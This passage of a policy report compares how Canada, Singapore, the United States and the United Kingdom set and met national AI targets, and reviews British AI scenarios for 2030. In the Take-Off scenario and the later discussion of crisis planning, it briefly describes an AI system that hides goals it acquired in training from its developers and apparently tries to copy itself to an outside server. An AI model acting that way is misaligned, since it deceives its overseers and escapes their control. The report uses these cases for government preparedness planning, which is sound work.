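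Canada's economy produces a little over C$3 trillion a year, so the 3% of GDP in the strategy is about C$100 billion, half the sum given there. The C$200 billion may be a total over several years, but it isn't described that way in the list of goals. The government also presented the figures more firmly to the public, as happened with South Korea's 455 trillion won. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) changed "nearly $200 billion" to $200 billion and "up to 250,000" jobs to 250,000.

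The new strategy includes over C$2 billion in spending, though Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) notes that it mixes new measures with ones already announced. Private partners have proposed 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030, but Canada's commercial users may need 5.5 gigawatts by then. The strategy's conclusion says that AI is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate and promises to "review and update" the plan, but sets no date.

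### Singapore drops its five projects

Singapore's first strategy, from November 2019, looked ahead to 2030 and centred on five national projects with dated milestones, in freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, personalised education and border clearance. A 2021 progress summary by Smart Nation Singapore, the government's digital programme, described specific systems within these projects. Officials expected one tool, which detected eye disease in people with diabetes, to screen 120,000 patients a year at all 22 public polyclinics. A chatbot sorted residents' complaints and sent each to the right agency, and a third system coordinated lorries and freight depots.

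Milestones like these are easy to judge because they only require checking whether, for example, a clinic has the screening tool. The eye-screening tool worked just as well after LLMs arrived, but once one general model could sort complaints and help teachers plan lessons, a list of five uses gave little guidance on what the country should do with AI.

The government replaced the strategy on 4 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT came out. Rajah & Tann Asia's *The Shape of Things to Come* (2023), a law firm's summary, links the change to rapidly changing technology and reports that the government now saw AI as a necessity, not just an opportunity. The government also announced shifts from a local to a global outlook and from projects to systems. The new strategy has ten "enablers", such as research, talent, data and compute, instead of the five projects. Its horizon is much shorter, at three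 to five years, according to the digital ministry's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (MDDI, 2023).

Any milestone of the first strategy dated after 2023 therefore counts as "replaced before its date", even if work on the projects continued.

### Fifteen thousand practitioners

The second strategy's main number is 15,000 AI practitioners, people with technical skills such as data science and machine learning. It is the only figure among the actions listed in Smart Nation Singapore's infographic. Business Today's *Singapore To Triple AI Pool, Build Iconic AI Site* (2023) describes 15,000 as more than triple the existing number, so Singapore started with fewer than 5,000.

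In May 2026 the Singapore government published an update to the strategy. It reports "good momentum" towards the 15,000 but gives no count, so nobody outside the government can yet tell whether the target is on course. The update also gives the period as five years, the upper end of the original three to five, which makes the target due in December 2028.

The one training scheme with regularly reported numbers is too small to help much. The AI Apprenticeship Programme had 300 graduates by September 2023, when the government planned to scale it up. By February 2026 it had trained over 400 since its start in 2018 (MDDI, 2026), roughly 100 more in two and a half years. More than 85% of graduates took AI engineering jobs elsewhere in the economy, and the rest joined the national AI programme that trained them. But most of the other 10,000 will have to come from universities, company training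 or abroad.

Officials have meanwhile shifted their focus towards workers who use AI in their own professions. GovInsider's *More early adopters of AI needed in Singapore* reports that the digital minister, Josephine Teo, said the country needed far more people proficient in using AI than it had envisaged, including lawyers, accountants and doctors. The 2026 update calls this the biggest shift since 2023. It adds a goal of making 100,000 workers "AI bilingual" within three years, meaning that they know their own field deeply and can apply AI to it. It also aims to retrain 40,000 technology professionals and support 10,000 firms.

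This is a sensible response to LLMs. The government also kept the 15,000 target alongside the new goals, so readers can still judge it against the old one. But "AI bilingual" will be even harder to count than "practitioner", and course attendance is a poor substitute because it doesn't show that everyone who attended became bilingual. In 2025, more than 105,000 people took 137,000 places on state-supported AI courses, according to *Take-Up Rate of Skillsfuture-Supported AI-Related Training Course* (2026) from Singapore's Ministry of Education. The ministry does report people as well as places, which Japan did not.

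### A regional language model, and other results

Along with the new strategy, Singapore put S$70 million into language models for Southeast Asia, whose languages the leading models covered poorly. It also aimed to build the country's research skills and train people, according to the *National Multimodal LLM Programme* from IMDA, the government's media and digital development agency. The main results are SEA-LION, a family of text models, and MERaLiON, a model for understanding speech, including local accents.

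By May 2026, organisations had deployed SEA-LION over 60 times. The Indonesian technology group GoTo built its own model on top of it. Sixty deployments could mean millions of users or a few hundred, so the count is weak evidence of demand. The project also relies on partners such as Google and Alibaba, so Singapore has adapted frontier technology more than it has become independent of it, which was the realistic choice with S$70 million.

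Singapore set no target for the share of firms using AI, but it publishes the figures. Between 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 4.2% to 14.5% among small and mid-sized firms, and from 44% to 62.5% among larger ones. Both increases were faster than the EU's. The government cautions that most firms worldwide are still experimenting and few see returns across the whole business.

Singapore's approach to compute allows for uncertainty better than a chip target would. The country is short of land and energy, and the update describes the future supply of compute as uncertain. One of its research supercomputers has 320 GPUs, fewer than a hundredth of India's total. From 2026 the government is adding a new machine as part of a platform that combines local hardware with cloud services and partner centres abroad. The local machines can handle steady demand, and researchers can rent more capacity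 when they need it. However, everybody else may want to rent at the same time, as happened in 2023.

*Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (Heijmans, Högklint and Ferreira Gomes, 2026) compares Singapore's policies with those of three European countries and says it is too early for a meaningful evaluation because most of the measures are so new. That is reasonable for now, but if Singapore's government rewrites its priorities every two or three years, the measures may always be too new to evaluate.

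### The United States ignores its own commission's number

The United States began with an executive order, signed by President Donald Trump in February 2019, that created the American AI Initiative. The order directed federal agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open up data and computing to researchers, help set technical standards and train workers. It provided no new money and did not specify how much priority agencies should give AI.

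The best-known American numbers came from outside the administration. Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its *Final Report* of March 2021 urged the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. It also recommended doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Neither Congress nor the president adopted these recommendations as policy, so the government did not break a commitment by falling short of them.

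Spending fell far short of the commission's path. The table compares the two in billions of dollars, using spending figures from Stanford HAI's *AI Index* reports for 2023 and 2024.

| Budget year | Recommended | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2023 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 1.9 (requested) |
| 2025 | 16 | – |
| 2026 | 32 | – |

Spending was close to the recommended path in the first year but less than half the recommended amount in the second. Broader counts give higher totals, but even those are closer to $3 billion for 2025 than to the recommended $16 billion. The recommendation was probably never practical. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, has a budget of about $9 billion for all of science, and Germany struggled to spend €2 billion on AI in five years.

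American companies built the leading LLMs anyway. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $109 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI, more than three times what the commission wanted the government to spend in 2026. The commission may still have been right about research, because companies pay for what they can sell, and university scientists had little access to computers large enough for LLMs. The commission had recommended a shared national computing resource for these scientists, and the government started a pilot in January 2024. It had also called for incentives to make chips in the United States, which Congress funded with about $50 billion in August 2022. The chip law is the best American evidence for investing in general capacity, because LLMs made it more valuable even though lawmakers passed it three months before ChatGPT's release and had cars and weapons in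 mind as much as AI.

Readiness by 2025 can't be measured because the commission set no test for it before closing in October 2021. The commission described readiness as service members having basic digital skills and access to the software and infrastructure needed to use AI widely. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a service based on Google's Gemini to its roughly three million staff. That might count as access to software, but it isn't evidence of digital skills.

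In July 2025 the second Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, with more than 90 recommended actions on innovation, infrastructure and international policy. The plan aims for global dominance in AI but doesn't define dominance, and it sets no figures for adoption, jobs or research spending. It does provide for some learning. The Labor Department is to study AI's effect on work, using scenarios among other methods. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are to compare their own use of AI regularly with that of rival countries and adjust their plans accordingly. This comparison comes close to a signpost, although the plan doesn't specify how large a gap should prompt a change.

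### Whether anyone would notice a failure

Canada shows that a government can find out about failures without headline targets. The law requires an evaluation of the government's CIFAR funding every five years, and ISED publishes the results. The second evaluation reported the late computers, the fall in the talent ranking and weak coordination between programmes. A target for the number of chairs would not have revealed any of these. The objection to having few targets is stronger for adoption. The second phase was supposed to get AI into use, but the government set no minimum level of adoption and did not make the gap a central concern until 2026. In the meantime, targets were listed as met because they had been set below the starting level.

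In Singapore, members of parliament have had to ask how the government judges its AI programmes. In February 2026 He Ting Ru, an opposition MP, asked whether an extra US$50 million for AI skills had met its objectives and how the government knew. MDDI cited the 400 apprentices and four research fellowships. Those are real results, but no figure had been set beforehand, so 200 apprentices would have been an equally acceptable answer. In a second question, she asked which indicators the government uses to judge the language-model programme (MDDI, 2026). The following month another MP suggested judging the whole strategy by productivity instead of adoption, and MDDI (2026) answered that the government tracks the effect on productivity at national level. Singapore's one prominent target has not made progress easier to check, because nobody reports on it.

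The objection applies most strongly to the United States. Its strategies change with the president, and none committed the government to a result that a later administration would have to report. The success of American companies also makes it easy to overlook what the government failed to do. Non-defence research funding rose slightly each year, which would have looked like steady progress if the commission had not recommended $4 billion for 2023.

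## United Kingdom: revised plans and scenarios for 2030

British governments have rewritten their AI plans about every two years. Conservative governments agreed a "sector deal" with industry in 2018, published a ten-year strategy in 2021, and turned to computing power and the safety of the most advanced models in 2023. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 cancelled a large supercomputer, adopted a new plan in January 2025, and revived the supercomputer later that year. Officials have published two sets of scenarios for AI in 2030, which address uncertainty more directly than any of the plans.

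### The numbers of 2018

The AI Sector Deal was a package of nearly £1 billion from government, industry and universities. The UK government promised 200 additional PhDs a year in AI and related subjects by 2020–21, and aimed to support at least 1,000 PhD places "at any one time" by 2025. In a press release, the government also announced money to train 8,000 specialist computing teachers. The results in the table come mainly from the government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021).

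| Promise | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 200 extra PhDs a year by 2020–21 | Funding for 16 training centres to deliver 1,000 PhDs over five years | Probably met |
| 1,000 PhD places at any one time by 2025 | No published count | Not measurable |
| 200 industry-funded master's places | 18 named sponsors, no number of places | Not measurable |
| Money to train 8,000 computing teachers | Missing from the 2021 list | Not measurable |
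| Research spending of 2.4% of GDP by 2027 | Above 2.4% after a statistical revision in 2022 | Overshot, through a change of method |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. If a PhD takes four years, an intake of 200 a year adds up to 1,000 students over five years, but no more than 800 are studying at once. The government may have meant to include places it was already funding, which would have made 1,000 much easier to reach. By 2021 it was describing the goal as 1,000 new PhDs over five years, which the training centres could meet on their own.

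The research target, which the European Commission's *United Kingdom AI Strategy Report* treats as a long-term objective, covers all research, not just AI. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics changed its method to count small firms' research better. The new figures put the country above the 2.4% target five years early because they included research that British firms were already doing but the old method had missed.

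The ten-year strategy of September 2021 set few outcome targets that officials could later miss. It mostly listed actions for the government to take within three, six or twelve months. One of these, assessing how much computing capacity the country needed, had larger consequences than any number in the sector deal.

### A supercomputer cancelled and revived

A government-commissioned review of computing reported in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release. *Compute infrastructure and the AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the technology trade association techUK, credits the review with exposing a serious shortage of public computing capacity. The government responded with two projects. One was the AI Research Resource, a group of supercomputers for AI research, starting with Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. The other was an exascale machine in Edinburgh, able to reach an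 exaflop at the high precision that scientific simulation needs.

In November 2023 the government hosted an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test the most advanced models. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, had tested 30 of these models by January 2026, according to the government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). There was no target for the number of tests.

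In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved the planned £800 million Edinburgh supercomputer. Ministers said their predecessors had announced it without setting the money aside. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes the long argument between the two parties that followed. In 2025 the government revived the project at up to £750 million, with a planned start in 2027. Builders had finished the building's frame by September 2026, according to *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026) by EPCC, the Edinburgh centre that will run the machine. That leaves at most 15 months to finish the building and install and test the computer.

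The lost year matters because the older machines are wearing out. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Compute Roadmap* (July 2025) warned that most public research systems would reach the end of their lives within 18 months. However, the delay means the Edinburgh machine can use a newer generation of chips suited to both simulation and AI.

In June 2026 the government announced a "new" £750 million for a national AI supercomputer, according to Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026), a Malaysian news report. This may be the same money the government had already announced for the Edinburgh machine. If it is for a second machine, it raises public spending on compute by more than a third from the £2 billion planned in 2025.

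### Twenty times what

The *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025 made 50 recommendations. In its response, the UK government agreed to expand "sovereign compute capacity by at least 20x by 2030". It did not give a baseline until July, when the roadmap put the baseline at 21 "AI exaflops" and the target at 420, with over £1 billion to pay for the expansion.

To their credit, officials chose this baseline when they could easily have used one a tenth the size. An infographic accompanying the progress report, also titled *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (UK government, 2026), shows capacity rising from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025, when Isambard-AI came into service. Twenty times the 2024 level is only 40 exaflops, and the country was halfway there within months of the promise.

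Like South Korea's computing goal, the roadmap's target doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic, and halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's advertised speed. The 399 exaflops still needed would take about 11,400 of the newest chips South Korea is buying, which are advertised at 35 petaflops each. They would cost about £1.2 billion at South Korea's price of roughly US$140,000 a chip, including installation and running costs. The budget is therefore plausible if officials count the fastest advertised speed, but they may need twice as many chips if they stick to the precision behind the original 21 exaflops.

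The roadmap also plans to rent some of the capacity from cloud companies. Renting suits uneven demand, but renting from an American company fits poorly with a promise of "sovereign" capacity.

Going from 21 to 420 exaflops in five years requires growth of 82% a year, or about 38 exaflops in 2026. The government planned to expand the Cambridge site sixfold by spring 2026. The national total in 2024 was 2 exaflops, so Cambridge had at most 2 before the expansion. Expanding it sixfold would add at most 10, bringing the national total to at most about 31. Cloud capacity could add more, and the government has earmarked up to £250 million for it.

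| Goal | Due | Latest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh supercomputer in service | 2027 | Building frame complete, September 2026 | On course, with little slack |
| 420 AI exaflops of public compute | 2030 | 21 in 2025, about 31 with the Cambridge expansion | Slightly off course at an even pace |
| At least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres | 2030 | About a third of that in 2025; five development zones chosen | Too early to judge |
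| 10 million workers with AI skills | 2030 | Over 1 million courses delivered by January 2026 | Unclear, because one person can take several courses |
| Fastest AI adoption in the G7 | No date | No named measure | Not measurable |

The second status is harsh, because the government planned to increase spending each year, to over £300 million in 2029, and the later purchases will buy faster chips. But this schedule means nobody will know until near the deadline whether the target is achievable.

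The 6 gigawatts is strictly a forecast of what the country will need. The roadmap warns that demand could be much higher if AI improves or spreads faster than expected. It gives no lower figure in case AI falls short of expectations, and no alternative plan for either outcome.

### How the first scenarios were made

The Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, prepared its first scenarios quickly for the November 2023 summit. The office's published version is *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). More than 70 experts contributed.

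The team grouped 27 uncertain factors into five "critical uncertainties" that matter greatly for AI's future and that nobody can predict well: how capable AI becomes, who controls it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which combine to give 32 possible futures.

To narrow down the 32 possible futures, the team used morphological analysis, comparing every outcome with every other and discarding combinations that did not make sense together. Ruling out a single pair of outcomes removes the 8 futures that contain both, and ruling out four pairs can be enough to leave 13. The team ended up with 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The team then wrote a story for each of the five and scored it from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

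| 2023 scenario | What happens | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Powerful open models cause accidents and misuse | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Technology firms' specialised systems replace staff | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Many actors run moderately capable systems, some for crime | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
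| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | One system may be too general for anyone to test fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | Progress is slow and investors look elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The vote selected scenarios for interest rather than likelihood, so the five scenarios chosen are not a representative sample of the 13. The team also deliberately left out any largely favourable future, because it assumed no new action by the British government and most of the experts thought a good outcome would require some.

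### The five scenarios of 2026

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science, working with the AI Security Institute and the technology department, replaced its earlier scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The team kept the five uncertainties with small changes and added the effect on jobs as a sixth, because how widely firms use AI is a separate question from how many people it replaces. Two extremes for each uncertainty would give 64 combinations, but the team again settled on five scenarios.

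| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access.)

In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028 for lack of compute, good data and better model designs. AI writes nearly all software but still can't handle open-ended work reliably. A fall in AI share prices in 2028 puts many start-ups out of business and temporarily slows British growth without causing a recession. Most firms give AI limited freedom, and the gain to the economy is small.

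The Open Frontier scenario has the same level of AI, but conflict in East Asia has disrupted the chip supply. Businesses turn to cheap models that anyone can download and modify, many of them Chinese. Britain becomes less dependent on American suppliers, but criminals and hostile states get the same tools, and attackers generally outpace defenders.

In the Augmented Growth scenario, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. Law, custom and a shortage of compute keep people involved in most tasks. Firms mainly use AI to produce more rather than to employ fewer people, and real wages rise as fast as they did in the 2000s. Earlier accidents have pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards.

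In the Transformation Economy scenario, equally capable AI arrives in 2029. Most firms automate whatever jobs they can, and only half of the people displaced find new work. Two American companies hold nearly the whole market, so much of the profit leaves Britain. Unemployed people spend less, which cancels most of the growth expected from the technology.

In the Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all intellectual work from 2029 and speeds up its own development. The leading American companies and the US government jointly control the best system, and other countries wait months for access. The system, which already runs critical infrastructure, acquired its own goals during training and has hidden them from its developers.

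The first four scenarios form two pairs, with AI equally capable in both scenarios of each pair. A department that compares Augmented Growth with Transformation Economy therefore has to explain the difference by who owns the technology and what employers do with it, rather than by how good AI became.

The office recommends three ways to use the five futures. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there. They can test an existing policy in all five to see where it fails. Or they can add a shock, such as the failure of a safety check everyone relied on, and see how it affects the plan. The office also tells officials to decide for themselves what to monitor so they can tell which future is approaching.

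### The 2023 set against events

The scenarios were not predictions and cannot fairly be marked right or wrong, but their lowest outcome for AI capability in 2030 proved too low. That outcome, set out in 2023, was AI that only answered when called on, with a person overseeing it. AI had passed that level by 2026, at least four years early, when companies were selling agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little help. The office cites measurements by the research group METR, in which the length of software tasks that leading models complete about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

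The new scenarios use a higher capability scale, on which even a score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026, so their scores are not comparable with those in the earlier set. One annex presents the change from the earlier "Wild West" scenario (capability 3) to the new Open Frontier scenario (capability 1) as a shift from continued progress to a slowdown, but much of the drop could come from the higher scale.

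Other parts of the 2023 report held up better. It predicted that a few large companies would stay ahead and open models would follow, and the 2026 evidence annex describes this pattern, with open models about three months behind. All five of the 2023 scenarios scored 3 or lower for cooperation, and in 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign an international AI summit's declaration. The evidence on jobs is weaker. Hiring has slowed most for junior and AI-exposed work, but nobody has firmly established that AI is the cause.

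The first set of scenarios was weakest on computing. According to that set, experts did not see compute shortages as an immediate concern. In all five of the new scenarios, limited compute restrains AI development or use to some degree.

Several of the changes listed in the annexes were not prompted by events. The old workforce scenario combined mass job losses with a middling score of 3 for AI use. The revised version raises the score to 5 because job losses would become widespread only after many firms had adopted AI. This was equally true in 2023, but the 70 experts consulted had not caught the inconsistency, perhaps because of the rush before the summit.

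The structure held up far better than most forecasts other governments made at the time. The team rewrote every story and all the evidence after less than three years, but the original uncertainties were still the right ones to consider.

### Testing the compute target in two futures

The author, not the government, devised the following test of the target of 420 exaflops by 2030. It assesses whether the government could reach the target in the Slow Burn and Transformation Economy scenarios, and what good that would do in each.

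In Slow Burn, the government probably reaches the target at a lower price than it expected. AI companies compete on cost after the 2028 crash, so chips and cloud time should be cheap just as the yearly budget peaks in 2029. Machines bought in 2027 look like a poor deal by then. But firms already have all the compute they can use, so the benefit goes to scientists, particularly those seeking a replacement for today's model designs. The roadmap does reserve some capacity for experimental chips.

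In Transformation Economy, the target is at risk. Demand for compute rises sharply, while high energy prices and slow planning decisions limit British supply. The mass layoffs begin in 2029, reducing tax revenue and raising welfare spending in the year the largest payment for compute is due. The government could then cut that payment to save money.

Reaching 420 exaflops would also do little to solve the main problem in this scenario, that British businesses have to rent computing abroad. Even 23,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each would draw only about 35 megawatts, or 0.6% of the 6 gigawatts the country is expected to need. Public machines would help universities and the AI Security Institute, but almost all of the shortage would be elsewhere.

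| | Slow Burn | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching 420 exaflops | Likely, and cheaper if bought late | Doubtful, because of power, planning and the 2029 budget |
| Who benefits | Mainly scientists | Scientists and safety testers, hardly any businesses |
| Main regret | Having bought too early | Having waited |

The two futures require opposite timing, so no purchasing date is right in both. The government could, however, plan sites and grid connections separately from chips. Sites and grid connections take years to arrange and lose little value if AI stalls, so it makes sense to secure them now. Chips lose value quickly, so the government could order them in yearly batches. It could use hourly GPU rental prices and the length of the queue for public machines to help decide the size of each batch. If rental prices halved within a year, for instance, the government could postpone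 the next machine and rent instead.

The roadmap already mixes owned and rented capacity, so the government would not need a new policy to do this, but it would have to treat the 420 figure as revisable and state in advance what would change it. Another analyst might weigh the same two futures differently, and the other three could add problems. In Open Frontier, for example, chips may be unavailable at any price.

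### What the scenarios leave out

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each future is. Scenarios normally omit such estimates, and if the office included them, busy officials would probably read only the most likely scenario. But the omission makes the results hard to use. The test above shows that buying early and waiting are each a mistake in a different future. To decide how much to spend guarding against each mistake, departments have to judge how likely those futures are, and without a published estimate, each will use its own unstated one.

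The scenarios also include no response from the British government. Readers could not use them to compare policies if they already assumed one. But the omission makes the later years less and less believable. In Transformation Economy, for example, ministers take no new action even when unemployment reaches recession levels.

The five scenarios also leave gaps among the 64 combinations. The report mentions one future that none of them covers, in which AI becomes very capable but firms hardly use it, because access is limited or because law and habit get in the way. This future is plausible, since business adoption is low in both the EU and Canada even though excellent models are already on sale.

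The evidence is weakest on how the scenarios have been used. The office says they are in regular demand and that departments across government have used them to test policies. In the main public example, the health department adapted three scenarios to health and social care and interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about the results. The published case study describes the method in detail but includes no example of a decision that changed because of it.

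The department also chose only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that advanced AI is coming anyway and that the open question is how the health system will use it. That may well be right, but testing a plan only in futures with highly capable AI can't show whether the plan depends on that AI. A hospital that cut radiologist training because it expected such AI would need to know. The department treated high AI capability as a given, although capability is the one of the six uncertainties on which the others depend most.

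The scenarios may still have had some influence. Advice to ministers is often confidential, and officials rarely announce that they dropped a bad idea after a workshop. The effect of Canada's scenario workshop is similarly uncertain.

### Worlds or capabilities

In August 2026, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) criticised the 2026 scenarios on different grounds, arguing that they explore possible worlds instead of what a government must be able to do in them. In the Take-Off scenario, for example, a leaked memo suggests that the leading AI system tried to copy itself to an outside server. The paper uses nearly the same event as an example and lists what a government would need to settle beforehand: who would detect it, which agency would be in charge, and what legal powers could make a cloud company shut the system down.

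They think answering such questions is easier than ranking risks by likelihood, which is what Britain's national risk register does. Pandemic influenza topped that register from 2008 to 2020. Preparations for it did not account for a virus that people without symptoms could spread, so they were of little use against COVID-19.

Their alternative has three steps. First, they collect crisis scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. Second, they list 65 government capabilities, each an action paired with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. For every scenario they judge whether each capability is relevant, whether a competent government could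 improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it would do. Third, they use a decision rule to choose among the capabilities. A cautious government might pick those that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while another might prepare only for the worst cases.

The team has tried this on 13 of the 65 capabilities, with no more than two people rating each. Getting institutions to act together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. All but one of the 13 had to be prepared in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 were indispensable at once, so a government with 11 of them might be hardly better off than one with none. The team treats the specific rankings as tentative, which is wise with so few raters.

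They also suggest that exploring possible futures may be a necessary step before anyone can study in detail how things go wrong, which is the best defence of the Government Office for Science. Their own work supports this, because they needed the five worlds of 2026 to show that their crises fall within the range of futures the government already takes seriously. They found that each crisis could happen in at least two of those worlds, though most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn.

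The two methods also suit different problems. A list of emergency powers would not have helped anyone decide when to buy chips, and it would not help an economics ministry worried about wages. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not specify when to invest in a capability either, so it needs signposts as much as the scenarios do.

The compute roadmap already provides for one of these capabilities by allowing the government to redirect public AI computers in an emergency, such as a health or security crisis. The Cabinet Office led a review of 23 national response capabilities in 2026, with help from the Government Office for Science, but Mengesha and colleagues found no body responsible for working out which capabilities AI would require.

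## Which kinds of target held, and why

Sorted by what they count, thirty of the main targets in these strategies turned out as follows.

| Kind | Target | Due | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Germany: 100 extra AI professorships | 2025 | 150 funded by 2023 | Overshot |
| Input | Germany: €5 billion of federal money | 2025 | €1.97 billion spent by early 2024 | Almost certainly missed |
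| Input | EU: €20 billion a year, public and private | 2030 | No longer a benchmark since 2024 | Replaced before its date |
| Input | EU budget: €2 billion for 2021–2022 | 2022 | €1.4 billion or over €3 billion | Missed or overshot |
| Input | Canada: 135 AI chairs | 2026 | 130 | Probably missed, narrowly |
| Input | South Korea: 10,000 public GPUs | 2025 | 10,104 by September 2026 | Met, perhaps late |
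| Input | India: 10,000 GPUs | 2029 | Over 38,000 by August 2026 | Overshot |
| Input | UK: 420 AI exaflops of public compute | 2030 | At most about 31 with the Cambridge expansion; even growth requires 38 in 2026 | Off course |
| Output | Japan: 250,000 students a year able to apply AI | 2025 | 250,000 places, completions unknown | Not measurable |
| Output | UK: 200 extra PhDs a year | 2021 | Funding for 1,000 over five years | Probably met |
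| Output | France: 3,700 students a year at three levels | 2025 | New way of counting in 2024 | Replaced before its date |
| Output | France: help 400 firms adopt AI | 2025 | About 700 began, about 120 went further | Overshot or missed |
| Output | Turkey: 10,000 postgraduates | 2025 | No count | Not measurable |
| Output | Canada: 250 active partnerships | 2026 | 357 | Overshot |
| Outcome | China: core industry of 400 billion yuan | 2025 | Over 1,200 billion | Overshot |
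| Outcome | China: core industry of 1,000 billion yuan | 2030 | Over 1,200 billion in 2025 | Overshot, on the wider count |
| Outcome | EU: 75% of firms using AI | 2030 | 20% in 2025 | Off course |
| Outcome | France: 10–15% of the embedded AI market | 2025 | No market share published | Not measurable |
| Outcome | South Korea: economic effect of 455 trillion won | 2030 | No way to isolate it | Not measurable |
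| Outcome | Turkey: AI contributes 5% of GDP | 2025 | No figure | Not measurable |
| Outcome | Turkey: 50,000 people employed in AI | 2025 | No count | Not measurable |
| Outcome | Singapore: 15,000 AI practitioners | 2028 | "Good momentum", no count | Unclear |
| Outcome | UK: research spending of 2.4% of GDP | 2027 | Above 2.4% after a revision in 2022 | Overshot, through a change of method |
| Outcome | Canada: 60% of firms using AI | 2034 | 12% at the start | Too early to judge |
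| Rank | China: world's primary AI innovation centre | 2030 | No agreed test | Not measurable |
| Rank | France: an institution in the top world ranks | 2025 | New measure in 2024 | Replaced before its date |
| Rank | South Korea: 3rd in digital competitiveness | 2030 | 15th in 2025 | Off course |
| Rank | Turkey: top 20 in AI indices | 2025 | Indices not named | Not measurable, probably missed |
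| Rank | Canada: 4th or better in the G7, Global AI Index | 2026 | 3rd | Met |
| Rank | Canada: 2nd in the G7, Stanford ranking | 2026 | 3rd | Missed |

(The United States has no row because its government never adopted the figures that its AI commission recommended.)

The kind of target is a poor predictor of whether a country reached it. Countries reached three of the eight input targets, two of the six output targets, three of the ten outcome targets and one of the six rank targets, but these groups are too small for the differences to mean much. The kind of target better predicts whether the result can be measured, since all eight input targets have a result of some sort, while eight of the other 22 targets are not measurable.

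### How far the government controls the quantity

Input targets did well only when they specified a number of things, such as posts or GPUs. Germany met its target for professorships, South Korea and India met theirs for GPUs, and Canada fell five chairs short. None of the three targets set in euros clearly held. Control alone therefore does not explain which targets held, since input targets should then have done best: a minister can fund a post without persuading any company to change how it works.

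A government can fill a post with one appointment or buy a chip with one purchase. A multi-year spending target needs parliament's approval repeatedly, and officials also have to agree which spending counts as AI. The posts and chips also cost less, so size may explain part of the difference.

Many governments do not know what they spend on AI. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that only 12 of the 27 EU member states have a dedicated budget for their AI strategy. The OECD surveyed all 27 governments in 2024, interviewed officials from 23 and checked its notes on each country with the authorities there.

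The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) by EUROSAI, the association of Europe's national audit offices, covers some of the same countries and found almost the same share. Of the eleven countries with an answer on budgets, 45% had a defined AI budget. Twelve audit offices, led by Israel's, examined how well prepared their governments were for AI. They chose nine topics by vote and worked through more than 92 shared questions between May 2024 and December 2025. France is the only one of the twelve countries with a row in the table.

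How much control a government had does not explain which outcome targets were met. China's government had less power over the size of its AI industry than Germany's had over its own budget, yet the industry grew to three times its target, while German spending fell well short.

### How ambitious the number was

Any target that a country passes by a wide margin looks unambitious in hindsight, so ambition has to be judged by what the drafters could have known at the time. That requires a baseline, which many of the targets lack.

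When the starting point is known, a target's ambition predicts fairly well whether it was met. Canada's institutes already had more than 250 partnerships when the period began, and Germany's 100 professorships were an increase of at most half. More ambitious targets required South Korea to climb seven places in a ranking and Turkey to climb 47 in one index. For 75% of EU firms to use AI by 2030, the share had to rise by about 7.5 percentage points a year from 2021, but its largest annual rise so far is 6.5 points.

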